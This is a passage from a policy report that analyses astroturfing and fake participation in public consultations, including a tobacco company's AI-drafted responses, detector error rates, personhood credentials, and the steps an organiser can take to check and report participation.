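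If these figures describe the same responses, about 707 of the 786 came from the tool, but the detector flagged only about 558 as fully machine-written. The other 150 or so customers may have edited their texts, or the detector may have missed them. The detector would also have flagged anyone who asked a chatbot for help independently of the campaign, so the 35 per cent does not measure how many responses the industry arranged.

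The tool was biased. The National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, reports that the tool offered users eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which supported stricter rules. In at least 50 of the texts, the software had inserted objections that the user had not chosen. The company's name appeared only in small print.

Philip Morris denied steering users, replying that they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. The Dutch advertising watchdog found that the campaign and the tool strongly guided users and broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026). TabakNee belongs to a foundation that supported the complaint, but DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* also reports the breach. The ruling was about advertising, so it doesn't settle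 whether the customers believed what they sent.

The Commission said it was very concerned and would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. In the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve, Oosterhuis and Krul (2026), in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, proposed asking the government to press the Commission to examine them critically. They objected that the tool turned citizens into a channel for the manufacturer's commercial position.

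### Did the consumers answer for themselves?

Many people who responded to the nicotine consultation probably meant what they wrote. Centrum.cz's *Komise posbírala desítky tisíc návrhů, jak regulovat nikotin* quotes a Czech woman who wrote, under her own name, that she used to smoke, now has alternatives and doesn't want to lose them. Zaruk, in *EU Nicotine Consultations*, an opinion piece on Clearing the Air, argues that policymakers should listen to such experiences. A vaper who faces a ban on her preferred product has an obvious reason to respond, and she may simply have learned how from a poster in the shop where she buys it.

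We Are Innovation, a network that opposes the proposed rules, went further and treated the responses as a verdict. According to Magenta (2026), in *Tobacco*, the network found that over 90 per cent of them raised at least one substantial objection and about 2 per cent supported a stricter approach. The network's chief executive argued that such widespread concern points to a shared problem rather than a single interest. Centrum.cz notes that the analysis does not mention the campaigns that helped to mobilise the critics.

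Removing the machine-written responses would not have changed the majority. Suppose 35 of every 100 responses were machine-written and all 35 raised objections. Without them, 55 of the remaining 65 responses, or 85 per cent, would still be objections. In the UK vaping consultation, excluding the automated responses reversed the result. Here the figure depends much more on who chose to respond, and the 2010 comparison with a random sample is a reason to doubt that respondents were typical of the public. The Smoke Free Partnership, which campaigns for tobacco control, told Magenta that consultations "serve to inform policy, not to determine it" by volume. That rule is sound if it also applies to campaigns the Partnership agrees with. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an article hostile to anti-nicotine campaigners, cites an analysis by Clearing the Air of a 2021 consultation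 on corporate governance. The analysis attributed 99.9 per cent of the 473,461 responses to copy-and-paste forms from large campaign groups.

The Dutch responses came from people who scanned a code, answered questions and pressed send, so DutchNews's description of them as fake seems too strong. Nobody has shown that the campaign invented participants or counted them twice. It is still a borderline case of inauthentic participation, because it hid the source of the text. The Italian tobacconists' standard text appeared word for word in thousands of responses, so officials could see that it had a common source and count the copies. A language model can word each response differently, which removes that evidence. Officials who read a first-person account of somebody's smoking habits in a Dutch response could not tell from the text that a tobacco company's software had drafted it.

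### Who bears the errors

If an organiser cannot settle such questions and deletes everyone a detector flags, most of the people deleted may be honest. Suppose 30 of 1,000 participants are inauthentic, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 27 inauthentic participants and about 49 honest ones, so only about 36 per cent of those flagged are inauthentic.

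The test flags 90 per cent of inauthentic participants and 5 per cent of honest ones, so an inauthentic participant is 18 times as likely to be flagged. But there are 32 honest participants for every inauthentic one, so most flags fall on honest people. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 0.3 per cent of honest participants while still catching 90 per cent of inauthentic ones.

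If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 24 of the 27 inauthentic participants and only two or three of the 49 honest ones, so about 91 per cent of the participants who failed both tests would be inauthentic. But the church newsletter causes both the burst and the matching votes, so a second test would largely flag the same churchgoers.

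The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly among honest participants. Suppose 100 of the 970 honest participants belong to a minority whose members vote alike, and the test wrongly flags 40 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of the other 870. The test still wrongly flags about 49 people, but 40 of them now belong to the minority. The table shows how this changes the minority's apparent share of the participants.

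| | False identities vote with other camps | False identities imitate the minority |
|---|---|---|
| True share among honest participants | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Apparent share if the organiser deletes nobody | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Apparent share if the organiser deletes everyone flagged | 6.5% | 6.8% |

In both cases, deletion harms this minority more than the false identities do. It also removes people who may have had few other chances to be heard. The organiser would probably not notice, because the smaller minority would look like the result of a successful clean-up.

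The European Commission has at times preferred to accept some false participants. Its *Tobacco public consultation 2018* records that the Commission received 11,410 replies and excluded 22 that appeared to be duplicates from the same organisations. It kept possible duplicates from individuals, because two people can have the same name.

### What could settle a case

A dispute over an earlier consultation, on tobacco tax, shows how little text analysis can settle. The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 18,480 responses. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Une consultation publique sur la révision de la directive* (2025) reports that Impact Unfiltered, a firm that opposes industry lobbying, claims actors linked to the tobacco industry automatically generated about half of the responses. Nearly 8,000 repeated the same argument. The Critic cites an opposing analysis by Clearing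 the Air, which found no sign of bots and little repeated text. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), a conference abstract from the University of Bath, found several large groups of near-identical submissions but doesn't give their number or size.

Even an agreed count of the copies would not show deception. A growers' association told Ressese (*Health groups*, 2026) that organisations normally help their members to respond, and the Italian tobacconists had done so on a large scale. A deceptive campaign could also avoid leaving copies, because software can now reword a text thousands of times.

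Evidence from outside the responses can be more conclusive. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* mentions that some submissions in the names of public health experts are believed to be fake. If an expert confirms that they neither wrote nor approved the text, that submission is fraudulent, however ordinary it looks. But the denial is weak evidence about the other 18,000 submissions, and the same limit applies to the denials from the three people in Southern California who disowned emails sent in their names.

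Evidence of payment has to be interpreted more carefully. Philip Morris owned and paid for the drafting tool, which shows who was behind the campaign but not that its customers were insincere. A hidden payment to a respondent for giving a particular answer would be much stronger evidence of deception.

Organisers' instructions to participants are often the best evidence, because they can reveal an intention to deceive. "Please agree with these four statements" is ordinary campaigning, but "use a different email address each time" or "don't mention who sent you" asks participants to conceal something. The drafting tool's records could also help by showing which arguments each user selected, which ones the software added, and whether the user changed the text before sending it.

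In the tax consultation, a Commission official said that some contributions had probably been coordinated and did not necessarily represent individual opinions. A supply-chain security association that had taken part told Ressese that the Commission had a duty to present clear evidence for such a serious allegation. That demand is reasonable, because the remark casts doubt on every respondent without identifying any. The Commission could look for evidence by asking respondents whether they wrote what they sent. According to The Critic, even those who withheld their names from the public had to register with a name and an email address.

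## What can an organiser do before and after a small exercise?

An organiser can ask people whether they wrote their responses only if it has their contact details, so before the exercise opens it has to plan how to collect them. It also has to decide how people will join, which largely determines how many false identities get in.

### Choosing how people get in

| Recruitment | What it prevents | Main cost | Whom it excludes |
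|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | Only repeat visits from the same browser | Publicity | People who never hear about it |
| Single-use invitations | Extra identities created by outsiders | A reliable list of addresses | Everyone who isn't on the list |
| Paid panel | Many duplicate accounts, if the company checks its members | A fee for each response | People who don't join panels |
| Random selection | Groups that volunteer in order to sway the result | Letters, reminders and many non-replies | People missing from the register, and everyone not selected |
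| Proof-of-personhood credential | A second identity from the same issuer | Setup, and possibly fees | Everyone without the credential |

Using an open link saves only a small part of an exercise's total cost. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) write in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that the main cost of online dialogues is usually the staff time needed to recruit and inform participants, run the conversation, interpret the results and persuade decision makers to use them, rather than the technology. An organiser who already has a list of addresses can probably afford to send each person a separate link.

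Single-use links stop one person from responding many times only if each person is on the invitation list once. If a movement lets anybody join its mailing list, an attacker can sign up forty email addresses a week before the invitations go out and receive forty valid links. An employer can avoid this problem by inviting people from its payroll. Paid panels, such as the one used for Collective Constitutional AI, also make it harder to join just before an exercise, but some people trade panel accounts.

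Random selection gives the best protection against organised groups, because nobody can volunteer. Suppose a city writes to 5,000 of its 500,000 adults and 332 take part. A group with 200 members would receive two letters on average. Even if both people took part, they would be 0.6 per cent of the participants, whereas all 200 could have taken part through an open link. The city still has to worry about who replies, since people with little time or little trust in the city may ignore the letter.

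### Proving that a participant is one person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person at most one. To use it, the holder's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the website check that the credential is valid without learning anything else about the holder. The website sees the same pseudonym each time the credential is used there, so it can refuse a second registration. Other websites see different pseudonyms for the same credential and cannot link them, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

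Issuers could check people in several ways. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a paper on designing such systems, describes existing projects that use tests only humans should pass, face or iris scans, or vouching by existing members. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but somebody with credentials from three issuers could take part three times if the organiser accepts all three. Accepting only one issuer excludes more people. The best-known issuer, World, scans irises. According to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*, close to 18 million people had completed the scan. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so a random group of 332 people would contain fewer than one of them on average. Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone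 in another* reports that World registers only adults, and that Kenya's data protection authority had World delete the data it had collected there, partly because World had given people cryptocurrency for registering, which made their consent doubtful.

World plans to charge applications for checking its credentials but keep the credentials free for users, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. It has also introduced a tool that lets AI agents act on behalf of verified people, so an agent answering a survey for someone may present a valid credential. Credentials also don't stop a client from paying holders to vote as told. Adler and colleagues propose a credential design and argue for it but don't report a trial, and they warn that such systems could give people unequal access to services.

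### What a verified coalition can still do

Even perfect identity checks would leave room for manipulation. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, August 2026) simulated a deliberative poll, in which people consider arguments before they vote. In the simulation, every voter was verified, nobody voted twice and nobody forged support for an argument, but a coalition of up to 25 per cent of the voters tried to control which arguments the others saw.

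Each simulation had 1,000 voters who voted in turn on a proposal such as a basic income. Before voting, each saw up to 20 arguments for the proposal and 20 against. Half the voters then cited an argument on their side, a tenth wrote their own, and the rest did neither. Each argument had labels for the reasons it gave, from a list of 30 per side. Syed and colleagues measured completeness, the share of the reasons on each side that appeared in the arguments a voter saw. Completeness averaged about 0.82 without a coalition.

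A published rule chose the arguments. Voters could link an argument to others that it supported or rebutted, and the rule ranked arguments by

score = own citations + ½ × Σ (link weight × citations of the linked argument)

One version of the score gave every link a weight of 1. The other weighted each link by the number of different people who had made it, divided by the number who had voted on the linked argument's side. Suppose one person writes an argument and links it to another with 40 citations, on a side with 400 voters so far. Using the factor of ½ from the paper's worked example, the link adds 20 points in the first version but only 0.05 in the second.

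In the most damaging attack, every coalition member wrote an argument giving the same two reasons and linked it to the two most cited arguments. The table gives completeness, averaged over two proposals.

| Coalition's share of voters | Links weighted by number of people | All links weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 15% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
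| 20% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.22 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.44 and 0.34 for the attack, which do not match its detailed results for a coalition of 25 per cent.)

The damage was also uneven, which the averages do not show. With a coalition of 15 per cent and links weighted by people, 58 per cent of voters saw fewer than half of the reasons on at least one side.

Repetition caused most of the loss. When a coalition of 25 per cent wrote just as much but chose its reasons independently, completeness fell only to 0.75. Coalition members who instead wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most popular one made no measurable difference. Members who worked in groups of 50 to support the same few arguments raised their link weights but produced far fewer copies, and completeness recovered to 0.76.

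Choosing arguments at random resisted the flood slightly better than the rule did, with completeness of 0.44 against 0.37 for the largest coalition. But it captured only 17 per cent of the citations that the best possible selection would have, compared with 55 per cent for the rule. Voters shown the random selections therefore saw many arguments that hardly anybody had adopted.

These voters were programs whose opinions never changed, so the study doesn't show whether the coalition would have changed the outcome of a vote. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that used the same simulator, also found that a flood of repetitive arguments did serious damage. It also assumed that false identities were impossible.

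A similar attack would be possible on Polis. If a coalition added 128 reworded copies of one statement to a conversation with 128 statements, and the software chose which statements to show at random, half of participants' votes would go to the copies. The median number of votes per statement would drop from 79 to about 40, making the other statements easier to swing. A moderator can remove the copies, though Goldberg and colleagues note that this takes considerable human labour. Identity checks would not help, because the coalition's members would all be real people.

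### Creating evidence while people take part

Records are useful only if the organiser can link them to individual responses. Federal Times (2019) reported that US government websites for public comments recorded visitors' country, browser and time of visit. But the sites did not link these details to individual comments, so agencies could not use them to tell whether one person had submitted several.

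An organiser could change the exercise in several ways to create better evidence. The argument for these changes in this report is based on arithmetic, so an organiser should test them with planted false identities before relying on them.

**Random assignment of statements** is most useful if the software also records which statements it showed to whom. Any vote on a statement that the participant was never shown must then have bypassed the ordinary interface. Random assignment also lets the organiser limit the influence of identities that keep voting until their target appears. Suppose ten of them do this on a statement with 79 honest votes. They cast 10 of the 89 votes, or 11 per cent. If the organiser counts only votes on the first ten statements each participant saw, each identity has a 10 in 128 chance of seeing the target among those ten. Together they would add 0.8 votes on average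 to at most 26 honest ones, or about 3 per cent of the total. An attacker who knew the rule would need about 128 identities to add ten votes. However, the smaller count is less precise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points instead of 5.

**Shared divisive statements** make participants easier to compare. In an open-ended conversation, two people may have only eight statements in common. If everybody also votes on the same ten evenly divided statements about unrelated topics, there are 1,024 possible combinations of "agree" and "disagree". With 332 participants, each combination would have about 0.3 people on average, and five or more people would give the same combination in only about 2 per cent of honest conversations, so twenty careless copies would be obvious. If the statements were related, these groups would be larger because people in the same opinion camp would tend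 to answer alike. A careful controller could vary the answers without losing anything, and the ten votes would take up about a third of a typical first session.

**Repeated statements** can expose random clicking. If the organiser repeats three statements in different words, and honest people give the same answer to each 90 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of them would answer differently at least twice. A script that chooses at random among agree, disagree and pass would do so in 74 per cent of cases. This check would not detect a survey agent that remembers its answers.

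The organiser could include a **free-text question** about how people heard about the exercise and why they took part, then compare the answers with its own publicity. A person running forty identities would need forty believable stories. A language model can write those in seconds, so the question is more likely to expose a careless controller than a careful one.

An organiser who **logs invitation times** knows when to expect honest bursts. The log is more informative if the organiser sends single-use links in random batches. Suppose 100 people receive links each day for six days. Most people who arrive in the hour after Wednesday's batch should be using Wednesday's links. If a burst contains equal numbers from every batch sent so far, something other than the latest invitation caused it, perhaps a reminder in a group chat or one person who has collected other people's links.

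### Contacting a random sample

After the exercise, an organiser with contact details can choose participants at random and ask whether they took part. If a share f of participants are false, the chance that n checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 30 checks, the chance of finding at least one false identity is 96 per cent if 10 per cent of participants are false, but only 60 per cent if 3 per cent are. Finding at least one of ten false identities among 332 participants with 95 per cent probability would take about 85 checks. These figures assume that everybody replies and that no false identity confirms. Even then, if all 30 people checked confirmed, the organiser could rule out only a false share above about 10 per cent. Ten or twelve false identities can be enough to change a result, and they would make up only about 3 or 4 per cent of a median conversation.

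The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done such a check on a large scale. It randomly sampled comments that ten agencies had received between 2013 and 2017 and, according to its announcement of the survey, emailed two questions to the address on each. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) estimates that 48 to 87 per cent of these commenters, depending on the agency, confirmed their comment, and 5 to 30 per cent said they had not made it. At the agency with the lowest confirmation rate, at least 22 per cent must have done neither, perhaps because they did not remember.

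The survey shows that asking people directly can reveal a problem that the comments don't. But GAO could not check most comments at eight of the ten agencies because they had no email address. FedScoop also describes the 5 to 30 per cent as a share of those who replied. As in Southern California, people who had never heard of the comment attributed to them may have been more or less likely to reply than the others.

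Non-reply matters even more for invented participants because, unlike with a stolen name, there is no real person to deny taking part. Whoever controls them can ignore the organiser's message or answer "yes" from each email address. If an organiser contacts 30 people and 18 confirm, one denies and 11 don't reply, the share of fake participants in the sample could be anywhere from 3 to 40 per cent, even if every confirmation is honest. Reporting only the one denial among 19 replies would hide most of that uncertainty.

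An organiser can learn more about a suspected group by contacting it and a random comparison group in the same way. If two of 20 suspects reply but 36 of 60 other participants do, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The suspects may still be honest people who distrust the organiser, so the organiser should try another method, such as a phone call. Someone controlling forty accounts can confirm forty emails in a few minutes, but would find it much harder to hold forty conversations about why each person voted as they did. The organiser should start within days, and could have a separate recruiter make the calls so that nobody sees names and votes together.

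### How many false votes would overturn a finding?

An organiser can recompute the result without a suspected group to see whether it changes. If a church's sixty members supported a statement that would have won comfortably without them, the organiser can publish the result and doesn't need to investigate whether their participation was genuine. If the result does change, the organiser can publish both versions.

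The organiser can also state how many false votes would overturn each finding. Suppose 46 people agree with a statement and 33 disagree. Removing 13 "agree" votes produces a tie, and removing 14 produces a majority against. More generally, if a of n voters agree and a statement needs a share t to pass, the number of false "agree" votes that would bring it down to the threshold is

(a − t × n) / (1 − t)

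With a threshold of 50 per cent, this gives (46 − 39.5)/0.5 = 13. With a threshold of 55 per cent, it gives 5.7, so six false votes would be enough. Readers can compare these figures with the size of a group the organiser could realistically have missed. Thirteen participants are 4 per cent of a median-sized conversation, and a group that small may be impossible to detect.

Bridging scores can be even more fragile. Twelve extra votes lifted the hypothetical statement to a Polis score of 0.724, just above the cutoff in Collective Constitutional AI. Removing only one of those votes would lower the score to 0.721, just below the cutoff. After removing a suspected group, the organiser should also let the software regroup the remaining participants, since the removed votes may have shaped the opinion groups.

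### Comparing the result with other data

As another test, the organiser could ask 300 randomly selected people, recruited separately, to vote on the most important statements. Suppose 58 per cent of 79 voters in the open conversation supported a statement, but only 45 per cent of the random sample agree with it. That gap is about twice its standard error. With 30 statements to compare, about one gap that large would occur by chance.

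A real gap would not prove manipulation either, because self-selection could explain it, as it could in the Commission's comparison with Eurobarometer. The pattern of gaps across statements is more informative. For example, a targeted campaign becomes more likely if the two samples agree on 27 statements but differ sharply on three that would benefit the same company. The organiser can also avoid having to explain the gaps by using the open conversation to collect ideas and the recruited sample to measure support for them.

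Pooling records from several exercises would address the lack of history. If the same people cast 30 votes in each of ten exercises, the organiser would have 300 votes per person and could also see which groups repeatedly arrived together. But the organiser would hold a record of each person's political opinions over several years, which could do great harm if it leaked. The credentials that Adler and colleagues propose would prevent separate websites from combining such records, though a single website could still recognise a returning participant. Goldberg and colleagues also point out that many dialogues are one-off experiments, so there may be little history to pool.

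Organisers can share general patterns at much lower risk. Hourly arrival counts and typical agreement rates from earlier exercises would give a new organiser a baseline that the current attacker has not distorted, without identifying anyone. The earlier exercises would need to be similar to the new one, because participation on a movement's launch day is very different from participation in a city consultation.

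### Fixing the exclusion rules in advance

An organiser that chooses its exclusion rules after seeing the votes can change the result, even without meaning to. If it considers five reasonable rules, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reversing a close finding, the chance that at least one reverses it is 67 per cent. The organiser may then find good reasons to prefer the rule that gives the answer it expected.

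Before the exercise opens, the organiser could commit to merging responses that used the same single-use link, removing votes on statements the software never showed, and removing responses that their supposed authors deny submitting. It could also commit to contacting a suspected group before removing anyone, and to keeping people who are suspicious only because they vote alike. CIP likewise set its criteria for moderating statements in advance.

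Publishing the rules may help attackers, so The Computational Democracy Project keeps some details of its checks private. How much it helps depends on the rule. Syed and colleagues argue that an attacker learns mainly from their published rule that a successful attack needs many people. But an attacker who knows that the organiser investigates any address with more than five responses will send only five from each. An organiser could give the exact threshold to an independent auditor before the exercise opens and publish it afterwards.

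In the final report, the organiser should state how many responses they removed or merged, under which rule, and what the result would have been without those changes. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) describes US agencies that posted duplicate comments individually, as attachments to one comment, or as a count. Practices varied even within an agency, so someone counting the posted comments could get a false picture of who had taken part. GAO later recommended that agencies explain the limits of their data. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission published a guide to its comment data that indicates whether the agency verifies information from outside sources.

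People whose votes are removed should also have a chance to object. An organiser with contact details can write to them before the final count and allow a week for replies. The organiser of an anonymous exercise can't do that, so they should keep the removed votes in a separate file and restore them if somebody shows that the rule excluded the wrong people.
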